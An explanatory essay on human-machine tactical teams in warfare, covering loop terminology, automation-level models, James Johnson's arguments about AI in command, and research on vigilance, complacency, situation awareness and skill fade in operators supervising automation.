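# Human Cognitive Limits and Accidents in Human-Machine Tactical Teams

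## What is a human-machine tactical team, and what counts as an accident?

A human-machine tactical team consists of people and partly autonomous machines that share one combat task, such as identifying an aircraft, choosing a target or firing on it. Armies and navies have long paired crews with automated defences. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, said in The Cipher Brief interview *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence* that at least 30 countries have such systems. Machines now also sort intelligence for the staffs who pick targets, and uncrewed aircraft have begun to fly beside crewed jets. In such teams, an ordinary lapse of attention or slightly too much trust in a display can lead the team to fire a missile at the wrong people. *The AI Commander* (2024), by the political scientist James Johnson, examines how such teaming affects command and moral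 judgement.

Specialists disagree about whether "team" is the right word. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department's technology centre, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) report that some military thinkers want to treat advanced machines as teammates because their behaviour goes beyond that of a tool. Ladetto has doubts. "Team" normally means a group with a common goal and some solidarity, and he asks whether "interaction" or "use" would describe the relation better. A looser definition is enough for studying accidents, under which a radar and the crew that reads it are a team when a task depends on both.

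### The tactical level

The US Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), divides warfare into four levels. At the national strategic level, a government sets its aims, and at the theatre strategic level, regional commanders turn those aims into a strategy for their region. At the operational level, headquarters plan and run campaigns. At the tactical level, forces fight battles and engagements. For example, deciding to defend an ally is strategy, and deciding which of the ally's ports should get missile defences is operational planning. A crew is working at the tactical level when it judges whether an object approaching one of those ports is an attacker or an airliner.

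The levels differ most in their timescales. An engagement is usually fought between units of brigade size or smaller and lasts minutes or hours. Battles are also tactical, but they involve divisions and corps and can last from days to months. A campaign planner who distrusts an estimate can usually send it back for more work, while an air-defence crew may have to act on the information it has. The Army adds that the levels have no fixed boundaries, and a mistake on one screen can quickly become a problem for a government.

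### Three kinds of team

The oldest kind is the air-defence crew with an automated engagement system. In the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, operators watch screens that show the aircraft and missiles the radar has found. The system labels each "track", the moving record of one object, as friendly, hostile or unknown, using the object's speed, height and course, and its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer in code. It then ranks the threats. The crew can order each launch or set the system to fire automatically at objects that meet certain criteria. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, observes that operators of air-defence systems may have only seconds to authorise a launch.

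A targeting cell works more slowly and with more paperwork. It is a group of officers and analysts who find possible targets, check them and pass them to a commander. Another unit usually fires. The cell uses a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends actions that a person may accept or reject. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, for example, has used the Maven Smart System, which shows satellite images and other feeds on one screen and marks objects that look like military equipment. Bode distinguishes three uses of such software: describing what the sensors have collected, predicting what may happen, and prescribing a course of action. She also warns that the data often lack the context needed to understand human behaviour. A picture of men loading a truck, for instance, does not show why they are loading it.

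A pilot may also work with "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one into defended airspace. Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for this role. The pilot gives the wingman a task, such as searching ahead, and the wingman largely flies itself. The pilot must therefore fight from a cockpit while directing other aircraft. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, a US Navy officer's study of autonomous weapons and moral injury, Alexander (2025) imagines another arrangement, in which an infantry squad sends a ground robot ahead as its "point man", the first to meet the enemy.

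### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in terms of a decision loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act without that person's approval. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts unless somebody stops it, often within a short time limit. A person is *off the loop*, or *out of the loop*, when the machine finds and attacks targets with nobody supervising. One weapon can move between these arrangements. A Patriot crew is in the loop when it must order every launch, and on the loop once it has switched the battery to automatic. Bode cites reports of Ukrainian loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike) that use force without human approval in the last phase of an attack.

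The labels obscure a disagreement about whether a weapon under human supervision counts as autonomous. Bode uses "autonomous weapon" only for weapons with the human off the loop. The Pentagon's definition, which Alexander quotes, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, expressly including weapons that a supervisor can override. Under the Pentagon's definition, a crew on the loop is supervising an autonomous weapon.

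Both labels also describe only the moment of firing. An officer who has studied a building for a week and an officer who has looked at a red symbol for four seconds are equally "in the loop" if each must press the button. Telling them apart requires looking at the work that precedes firing.

### Four stages a machine can take over

The usual tool for doing so comes from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies this scheme to the three teams and shows a typical division of labour, which varies with the equipment and the orders of the day.

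| Stage | Air-defence crew | Targeting cell | Pilot with loyal wingman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar finds and follows objects; IFF queries them | Software pools images and other feeds | The wingman's sensors feed the pilot's display |
| Analysing it | System labels each track and estimates the threat | Software marks possible targets | Software sorts and identifies contacts |
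| Choosing | System ranks threats; crew approves, or lets it run | Software may rank options; a commander decides | Pilot sets the task; the wingman works out how to fly it |
| Acting | Launcher fires and the missile homes in | Another unit strikes | Wingman flies, and may release a weapon on command |

For the choosing stage, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-step scale that grew out of Sheridan's earlier work. At the bottom the computer gives no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human. At step five the human is in the loop, and the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At step six the human is on the loop, with a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The distinction that dominates public argument about these weapons is therefore one step on one of the four stages, and a system can be at either step while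 machines do nearly all of the gathering and analysis.

That is why a veto at the end can be worth much less than it seems. Suppose a system marks 100 tracks as hostile, two of them are friendly aircraft, and the officer with the veto has only the marking to go on. Out of general caution, the officer cancels five of the 100 engagements. On average, those five will include 0.1 of a friendly aircraft and 4.9 attackers, because caution alone spares both at the same rate. To pick out the mistakes, the officer needs some evidence that does not come through the same machine, such as a pilot's voice on the radio, a flight schedule, a second radar that works differently, or a view of the sky. Without it, even a sincere attempt at judgment depends wholly on what the machine did at the first two stages.

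Bode reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She argues that a person placed at the "tail end" of the process may give only the appearance of control, and that attention to that person distracts from earlier steps such as preparing the data. In her account, air defence leaves too little time for any critical assessment of the target. However, people also shape the first two stages by designing the sensors, choosing the data, testing the software and writing the rules of engagement, and Bode describes "life-cycle" models that count all of this as human control. These people do have real control, but they exercise it months or years earlier, when they cannot see the particular aircraft on the operator's screen.

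The four stages describe the work better than they predict what the worker will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may not describe what operators actually do. Real crews talk to one another, skip steps and go back. Parasuraman and his co-authors make the related design point that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing part of it. A person who no longer has to gather and analyze information has to check the machine's work instead, which has its own difficulties.

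### How "centaur" came from chess

People who expect a human-machine team to work well often call it a centaur, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The image comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing his rematch to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a PC running chess software. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers did the tactical calculation in which he had been stronger. In 2005, a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs running three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for working with the machines.

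Kasparov called the format "Advanced Chess". Nobody seems to have shown that he also coined "centaur", though later writers credit him with it. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the word to an online chess discussion of December 2001, in which one participant had to explain it to another. By February 2003 the *New York Times* was reporting on a "Centaur Room" on a chess-software publisher's website.

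Scharre brought the word "centaur" into military debate. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that the best thinking systems would combine machine speed and precision with human judgement, since machines are "brittle" and fail badly outside the conditions their makers planned for. That November, the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, gave a speech on human-machine combat teaming, which Scharre (2015) linked to "centaur warfighting" in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*. He wrote that mixed teams were the best at chess and would also be the best in combat. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* has since extended the term to staff work at the operational and strategic levels.

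The argument no longer holds for chess. In a podcast discussion, U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), Scharre said that programs had become so strong that a human partner adds nothing and "just gets in the way". The argument may still hold in combat, where the case for the human rests on ambiguity and surprise, which are rare in chess. Kasparov notes that both players in chess have all the information all the time, whereas poker has hidden cards and bluffing. A tactical team's situation is closer to poker. But his account of León is less encouraging for soldiers. He recalls that the games were far from perfect because the players were on the clock and had little time to consult their machines. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), doubt that humans will stay in charge and expect AI to direct teams of people.

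### What counts as an accident

An accident in such a team is unintended harm from an intended use of force. Someone meant to fire, or to let a system fire under set conditions, and the weapon hit people or things that nobody meant to hit. For example, in 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet. The Patriot cases were also friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. An accident can still be someone's fault, since the people involved or their commanders may have been careless or badly trained. The definition excludes the opposite error, in which a crew wrongly holds its fire and a real attacker gets through, because the crew used no force. However, the same confusion can cause both errors, and a remedy for one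 can make the other more likely.

Three neighbouring kinds of event fall outside the definition, though none of the borders is clean.

A deliberate unlawful attack is the easiest to distinguish from an accident, because its purpose is to cause harm. Harm that a commander foresees and accepts is harder to classify. If an officer orders a strike on an ammunition depot expecting that two people nearby will die, those deaths are not accidental, whether or not they are lawful. If the software mistakenly gives a clinic's coordinates as the depot's, the deaths at the clinic are accidental. A commander who knows that a system mislabels a certain share of its targets, and uses it anyway with little checking, falls between these cases. Nobody intended any particular wrongful death, but someone could have estimated the number of such deaths in advance. The better the commander knew the error rate, the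 less accurate it is to call the deaths accidents.

Enemy deception differs from an accident because the enemy intends the harm. An enemy may "spoof" a system by feeding it false signals so that it mistakes a friend for a foe. But the weakness that lets deception succeed also causes unintended errors. Rickli and colleagues list both surprising failures and spoofing as signs that AI-enabled systems are still brittle. A program that an enemy can fool with a decoy may also mistake a harmless object of the same shape for a target.

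Pure mechanical failure involves no judgement about a target. A rocket motor that bursts on its launcher can kill the crew whatever they believed about the target. A broken IFF transponder on a friendly aircraft is also a mechanical fault, but it contributes to an accident only when a crew, or a system the crew has set to fire, treats the missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Investigators cannot always tell afterwards whether a mechanical fault, a misjudgement or both caused an accident. The US Army warns in *FM 3-0* that the chaos of war can make exact cause and effect difficult or even impossible to establish.

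## What does James Johnson argue about human judgement and AI in war?

A person who approves a strike at the last moment depends on what machines have already gathered and sorted. In *The AI Commander*, Johnson (2024) argues from this kind of dependence that AI cannot remain a neutral tool that merely multiplies what commanders can do. He argues that it will probably become a "strategic actor" in war, whether or not anyone intends it. Most of the book's main chapters cover subjects he had already written about in articles in 2022 and 2023, which explain his reasoning in more detail.

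Johnson argues that good judgement in war depends on experience, culture and a sense of the political situation, which machines lack. He expects armed forces to adopt the machines anyway because they want speed, and people under pressure to rely on them. A machine that selects what a commander sees will, in his view, influence the commander's decisions. Since small actions in war can have large effects, even a machine used only for tactical work can have influence beyond the tactical level. Johnson concludes that people will matter more as the machines spread, and that their work will become harder.

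### Boyd's loop and the importance of orientation

Johnson's argument starts with the OODA loop, an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. In a dogfight, a pilot sees the other aircraft bank, works out what the turn means, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. People often take this to mean that the faster side wins, because its opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

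Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks this lesson leaves out the most important part. He prefers a fuller version of the loop that Boyd presented in 1995, in which orientation affects every other step. Boyd described orientation as a set of impressions that a person forms from inheritance, culture, past experience and events as they unfold. These impressions influence what the person notices and how they interpret it, and the results of each action change the impressions. For example, if two officers watch the same aircraft descend towards their ship, one who has just read a warning of an air raid might see the start of an attack, while one who knows the local airline routes might see an approach to an airport.

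Boyd's orientation roughly corresponds to the analysis stage in the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and his co-authors. Johnson objects that a program can find patterns in the data at this stage without understanding the aims, laws and habits of mind that give the data meaning. He applies this objection to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and headquarters across the armed services. The plan calls for AI to help "make sense" of the environment so that US forces can decide faster than an enemy. Johnson complains that its planners, like Chinese military researchers with similar hopes, have considered the tactical gain and neglected the strategic consequences.

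Some critics find the loop too simple and of little use outside air combat, and others dismiss its borrowings from physics as pseudoscience. Johnson replies that Boyd meant the loop as a helpful analogy for how commanders think, not as a rigorously tested model. That is a fair defence of Boyd, but an analogy can only suggest that orientation deserves attention. To show that a machine without human orientation will do worse at a given task, researchers would have to compare its performance with that of humans.

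### The false dichotomy and the "AI commander problem"

In an essay for the European Leadership Network, written a little over a year into the war in Ukraine, Johnson describes two camps in the debate about military AI. One expects computers to make war more precise and humane by compensating for human weakness in combat. The other expects "killer robots" to lack common sense and moral responsibility, and wants to abandon military AI altogether. Johnson sees merit in both views, but he does not accept, for example, that machines must make war inhuman because they have no feelings. He notes that many drone pilots form emotional bonds with the people they watch and suffer lasting psychological harm, although people expected them to treat killing as a video game.

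Johnson calls "human versus machine" a false dichotomy, but he does not think that combining the two solves every problem. In *The AI Commander Problem*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Johnson (2023) argues against the idea that AI's "rational" efficiency can make up for human fallibility while people keep meaningful control. In the abstract, he calls this hope "Panglossian", or absurdly optimistic, because it neglects how people behave around machines, how fast future wars will move and how chaotic war is.

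Johnson's position is not entirely consistent. He opens his 2022 article by claiming that AI cannot reliably complement human commanders, let alone replace them. He later grants that it could monitor many data feeds at once, point out unexpected patterns and give senior officers fuller information, all of which sounds like complementing them.

The "AI commander problem" can arise even when no robot gives orders. Suppose a program receives 400 reports overnight and shows a commander the ten it ranks highest. The commander freely chooses how to respond to those ten, but if the eleventh would have changed the commander's mind, the program has altered the outcome even though nobody delegated the decision to it. The commander may never learn that the report existed. Johnson takes this point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a machine has power over people's "cognitive intake"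 when it controls what they see without disclosing what it has left out. One of AI's main selling points is that it reduces information overload, which it does by leaving things out.

Johnson also gives the example of a "digital triage assistant", which a NATO command and Johns Hopkins University were developing to rank casualties for treatment when medics cannot treat them all at once. He asks whether soldiers would follow the ranking when it conflicted with the facts in front of them, and who would be responsible if a patient died. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) agrees with Bode that a final veto over a strike comes too late to count as control.

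Calling the machine an "actor" could mean two things, however. It could mean only that the machine's output affects what happens, which is hard to deny but is also true of a map. Or it could mean that the machine makes the decision and in some sense owns it, and Johnson does ask whether autonomous weapons will become the "owners" of strategic decisions. The example of the 400 reports supports only the first meaning. His statement that AI will become an actor "by conscious choice or inadvertently" doesn't settle which meaning he intends, because he doesn't specify whose choice it would be. The most natural reading is that people may decide to hand over authority or drift into doing so.

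Other writers describe the machine's influence without treating it as a commander. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the pressing danger is that human commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up responsibility, rather than that machines will acquire moral standing of their own. Alexander borrows an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a chimpanzee and a stick together reach a banana. The stick contributes to the act without having a mind. Alexander infers that a soldier and an autonomous weapon can also act as one unit, with the soldier still morally responsible. This account explains most of what worries Johnson, and it leaves blame with a person, where a court or an inquiry could deal with it.

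### Why more autonomy may demand more of the operator

Johnson expects AI to give junior leaders more work, whereas buyers of autonomous equipment usually hope it will free soldiers for other tasks. In the late 1990s, the US Marine general Charles Krulak wrote of the "strategic corporal", a leader of a small unit whose decision on one street can affect a whole war. Johnson adds overseeing AI to that corporal's duties. For example, if software marks a figure on a roof as a gunman, the corporal must judge whether it is correct, and also whether it is reliable for figures seen at that angle, in that light, after the enemy has changed its tactics. Someone may also need to adjust the system during the fight.

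Johnson doubts that better recruitment and training will solve this, and says such leaders would have to be military, political and technological "geniuses" at once. The nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "genius" to mean the gifts of mind and temperament that let a commander act well amid confusion. Leaders who fall short may reconfigure their software without permission, ignore it, or launch countermeasures that conflict with their government's aims.

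The same technology also tempts senior officers to interfere. A general who can watch a street live can direct the squad there. Johnson calls such officers "tactical generals". They would undermine "mission command", the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Junior officers would get less practice at making decisions, which they would need if an enemy jammed the radio link.

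*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command*, which also uses Boyd's loop, is more hopeful. It suggests that Western forces may be especially well placed to use AI because they have a long tradition of decentralised decisions. Johnson does not measure how often generals interfere or how much corporals can handle, and he leaves open how the two trends will affect each other. He identifies a plausible way for command to go wrong but does not show how common it will be.

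### Why a tactical limit may not hold

Johnson thinks that limiting machines to tactical tasks, on the grounds that they lack strategic judgement, will do little to contain their effects. One reason is that tactical decisions have strategic results. He also expects several pressures to blur the line between prediction from data, which could in principle be left to machines, and judgement, which would stay with people. These pressures are people's readiness to trust machines, politicised intelligence, bureaucratic inertia, fear that a rival will move first, and disagreement among allies and enemies about risk and escalation. Training and wargames could help to keep the two roles apart.

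His essay for the European Leadership Network illustrates the claim with a fictional war in 2027. China invades Taiwan, and its stealth fighters attack with a swarm of semi-autonomous drones called "Little Dragons". Underwater drones off the coast warn the swarm that a US carrier group is near. The Little Dragons are low on battery power and out of contact with Chinese headquarters, so they must decide on their own whether to engage. The carrier, on a routine patrol, detects aggressive behaviour by Chinese torpedo drones and tries to decoy and destroy them. The swarm overwhelms the carrier's defences and disables the ship.

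The Pentagon answers with a limited conventional strike on Yulin, a naval base on Hainan island that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. An AI co-pilot on the US bomber works from a list of approved targets and chooses weapons and timing. Beijing believes the Americans are trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks US bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii to disable electronics. Each side is trying to make the other back down, but neither understands the other's signals.

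Johnson's story shows how a tactical decision by machines could start a strategic crisis. But the swarm's attack is the only one he expressly places outside human control. The Pentagon authorises the strike on Yulin, and Beijing chooses the attacks that follow. Governments misread each other in this way long before they had drones. The drones make the crisis develop faster, and nobody can call off the first attack.

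The story is also a weak argument against limits. A rule that drones must not attack ships when out of contact would have stopped the swarm, if engineers could build it in reliably. Johnson also includes limits on AI's authority among his proposed safeguards. His claim is therefore more convincing if it means that a tactical limit is not enough than if it means it is useless.

### The biases he names

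Johnson's argument depends on people misusing machines in predictable ways. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, he lists automation bias, anthropomorphism and over-reliance on machine outputs as threats to moral agency. The table compares the terms in his 2022 article and his essay with their usual meanings.

| Term | How Johnson uses it | Usual meaning | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
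| Automation bias | Soldiers under stress hand mental work to a machine and trust it too much | Relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own checking | Close |
| Cognitive offloading | A pressure that blurs machine prediction and human judgement | Using an outside aid, such as a written list, to save mental effort | Close, but offloading is often sensible |
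| Anthropomorphism | People see machines as human-like and so stop cross-checking | Attributing human traits to something that is not human | Partial |
| Einstellung effect | Leaders become readier to use a weapon because they have invested in it | Keeping to a familiar method when a better one is available | Poor |
| "Trust and forget" | Operators obey a machine as they would an expert | No settled meaning; resembles obedience to authority | An extension from people to machines |

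The Einstellung effect is the most clearly misused concept. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, people had to obtain 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution was to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several similar puzzles, Luchins asked for 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. Many people repeated the long method, although 23 minus 3 gives the answer. They did so out of habit, not because they had invested anything in the jars.

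Johnson describes something closer to the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. The two problems need different remedies. Varied training may help a crew that defaults to a familiar procedure, but a government attached to an expensive weapon needs advice from someone with no stake in the purchase.

He also conflates anthropomorphism with automation bias when he says that people who see machines as human-like may let them replace "vigilant information-seeking" and cross-checking. Failing to check is automation bias, and it also happens with machines that people don't see as human-like, such as when drivers follow satellite navigation down the wrong road.

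### What kind of evidence he offers

Johnson supports his argument mostly with theory, combining Boyd and Clausewitz with complexity theory and the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. He also uses an analogy with medicine. Two medicines taken together can have more than double the effect of one, and he suggests that several algorithms acting together could similarly turn a small change into a large and unexpected one. These arguments make the danger conceivable but don't show how often to expect it.

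Johnson relies little on real events. A footnote in the 2022 article mentions the US Navy jet that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. In the main text, Johnson praises the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 told his superiors that an automated system's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Johnson wrongly describes the report as a "nuclear launch directive" that Petrov overrode. Petrov is still a good example of a person who doubted a machine and was right.

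Johnson (2023) acknowledges in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* that he relies mainly on civilian research because few unclassified military studies exist. He calls much of his discussion "conceptual and speculative".

Several of Johnson's claims can be tested. In his 2022 article, he says that people defer more to machines as a task becomes more demanding, hurried and stressful, and an experimenter can vary all three. Researchers can measure in a simulator whether extra autonomy adds to an operator's workload, and they could check exercise records to see whether generals with live video interfere more. The claim that AI becomes a "strategic actor" is harder to test, because in the weaker sense almost any useful tool qualifies. Johnson also predicts both that junior leaders will follow machines blindly and that they will ignore them without permission. Both may happen,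 but unless he says when to expect each, almost any behaviour will seem to confirm his view.

Published commentary on *The AI Commander* does little to answer these questions. The University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson announces new book "The AI Commander"* prints endorsements, including one from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the US military's Project Maven. R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general, praises the book's "creatively framed scenarios". These comments are promotional. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) is a proper, highly favourable review, but of Johnson's previous book, *AI and the Bomb*.

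### What machines could not do in 2022

Johnson's OODA article, finished a few months before the release of ChatGPT, covers only "narrow" AI, meaning programs built for particular tasks. He wrote that these programs did well at the computer game StarCraft II and in simulated dogfights, where the rules were fixed, but poorly in new situations. Unlike people, they could not reason to the best explanation of something puzzling or reflect on their own thinking. Johnson called problems such as misclassification, erratic behaviour and vulnerability to manipulation structural, and said that engineers could not simply patch them.

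Much of this is now out of date as a description of AI in general. By late 2026, general-purpose models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. As they work, they suggest causes for a fault, test them and change their approach when an attempt fails. The words "static" and "pre-defined", which Johnson often uses for algorithms, do not describe such systems well.

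Some of Johnson's doubts have held up better than others. An enemy can still feed a system false data, and there has been no nuclear war to learn from. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to check a label, far less time than a mathematician has to check a proof. Armed forces also keep equipment for decades, so a crew in 2026 may be using much simpler software than the best available.

Progress in AI therefore weakens Johnson's claim that people must stay in command because machines cannot cope with novelty. But it probably strengthens his claim that people will defer to machines, since a crew that has seen a system succeed a thousand times has little reason to question it. Deferring may even be the right policy on average, but it is dangerous in the rare cases where a machine that is nearly always right makes a mistake and the operator has to notice it.

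## Why is it hard to supervise a machine that usually works?

An operator who supervises a reliable machine spends most of a shift watching it work normally, but must still notice the rare failure, work out what has happened and take over, sometimes within seconds. During the Second World War, psychologists began to study why people find this hard, starting with radar operators, whose whole job was to watch the set.

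### Attention over a long watch

Radar observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched for the small "blips" that indicated German submarines. They missed more and more blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

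Mackworth replaced the radar with a dull laboratory task, the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one equal step every second. In 20 minutes it made about 1,200 movements and skipped a step 12 times, and the person watching had to report each skip. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most people's accuracy reaches its lowest point within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15.

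Mackworth also found that a half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message an hour into the session, urging people to try harder, improved performance sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. In another version, Mackworth told people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a "danger zone". This had no effect, even though people could evidently do better for a while.

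Modern monitoring shifts are often longer and no less monotonous. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* notes that controllers regularly work shifts of more than six hours. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes military drone missions as often monotonous and cites an earlier experiment in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated targeting task lasting just over 32 minutes.

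The decline does not always occur. In some experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours and hardly got worse, though they missed many signals throughout. In another, people who watched three displays got worse from the first signal. Nobody has fully explained the difference, so a crew's performance on a complicated display is hard to predict from the Clock Test alone.

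### Why people stop expecting failures

A person can miss a signal because it is hard to tell from the background or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Researchers can separate these causes with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such judgements that uses false alarms as well as correct detections. In many vigilance experiments, false alarms and correct detections both fall over time. This suggests that people often see about as well as before but have become more reluctant to report a signal. The ability to distinguish signals from the background seems to decline mainly when signals are faint, come quickly or make heavy demands on memory.

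The reluctance is partly rational. Suppose one movement in 100 is a skip, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. An observer who wants to make the fewest mistakes should report a skip only when the evidence favours one by more than 99 to 1. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 2 to 1. An operator supervising a weapon should therefore keep a low threshold for suspecting an error, because missing one is so harmful. But the operator sees on every shift that errors are rare, and may never have seen the harm one can do.

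People's expectations also persist after conditions change. The National Research Council chapter cites several studies in which people who had first practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test. After a year of quiet watches, a crew might likewise be less likely to notice when the machine starts to fail.

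*Complacency* means checking a machine too little because it has usually worked. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the experiment, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people the routine's detection rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

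After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed at a constant level were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine changed in performance every ten minutes. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, which suggests that steady performance can make people less watchful even when the machine isn't very good. Changes in performance give the user repeated reasons to check the routine.

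The researchers also tested people who had no flying or fuel to attend to. These people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Mackworth's observers also had only one task, yet their performance declined, so freedom from other work does not always protect attention. But the flight simulation shows why competing work, which a pilot with a loyal wingman always has, is dangerous. Busy people take attention from wherever it seems least necessary, and a machine that has been working well is an obvious choice.

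Ordering operators to pay attention may not help much. An old practice is to make them keep a written log of a steady process, but Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, concluded from Mackworth's work that nobody can watch for unlikely faults for long. An alarm therefore has to watch for them, and somebody must then notice when the alarm is not working.

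### Losing track of the situation

An operator who notices that something is wrong also needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. For example, an air-defence operator may perceive that a track is descending, understand that it is on the approach to an airport, and foresee that it will turn towards the runway in a minute. An operator who perceives only the descent may see only an aircraft coming down towards the battery.

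Endsley's 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, illustrates the problem with the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The experienced crew accepted a late change of runway and had to reprogram the flight computer. They typed "R" for a beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with that letter. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what had happened before turning back towards their route. The aircraft was descending all this time, and it hit a mountain. The crew knew their altitude, but Endsley finds no indication that they knew how close the terrain was.

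The crew saw they were off course and corrected it, so in that sense they caught the computer's error. But by then they had lost track of their wider situation, and trying to recover one part of it took their attention from the rest. An official reading a log of such an event might count it as a successful intervention until the last few seconds.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss in an experiment where people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on specialists' rules. When the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. The loss depended on how much control the person had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. Somebody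 who reads a recommended route can agree with it without thinking about the distances, obstacles and alternatives they would have to consider to work it out themselves, and so knows little that would help them choose a route when the recommendations stop.

The kind of help a machine gives also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a demanding control task, varied how the work was split between person and computer, and made the automation fail several times. In normal conditions, people did better when the machine carried out their decisions, but worse when it helped them devise a strategy. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if the machine had been lining up tasks in advance.

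*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that Onnasch and colleagues later analyzed many studies and found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but harmed situation awareness and made people worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect is an average, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of individual studies as somewhat mixed. A designer cannot assume that a moderate amount of automation will always avoid the problem.

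### Fading skills and the handover

The operator who takes over also needs the skill to do the job, and Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly skilled operator may have lost it after months of monitoring. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. If an out-of-practice operator's first correction goes badly, it is hard to tell whether the plant is still faulty or the correction was clumsy. Automated plants at the time still relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would have no chance to acquire the same skills.

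Losing mental skills may be a greater concern for tactical teams than losing physical ones. *I think, therefore I hit*, a study of performance in complex aviation tasks, notes that people usually retain physical skills for years but lose cognitive ones much sooner. *Highly automated driving* similarly reports that drivers who take back control from a self-driving car have little trouble with the physical handling, and more with getting their perception and thinking back to the task. An air-defence operator has almost no physical handling to do, so the skill that fades is the ability to judge from a track what the object probably is.

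Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up before taking over. Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* reports a similar finding from driving research, in which people with more time to respond took over more accurately.

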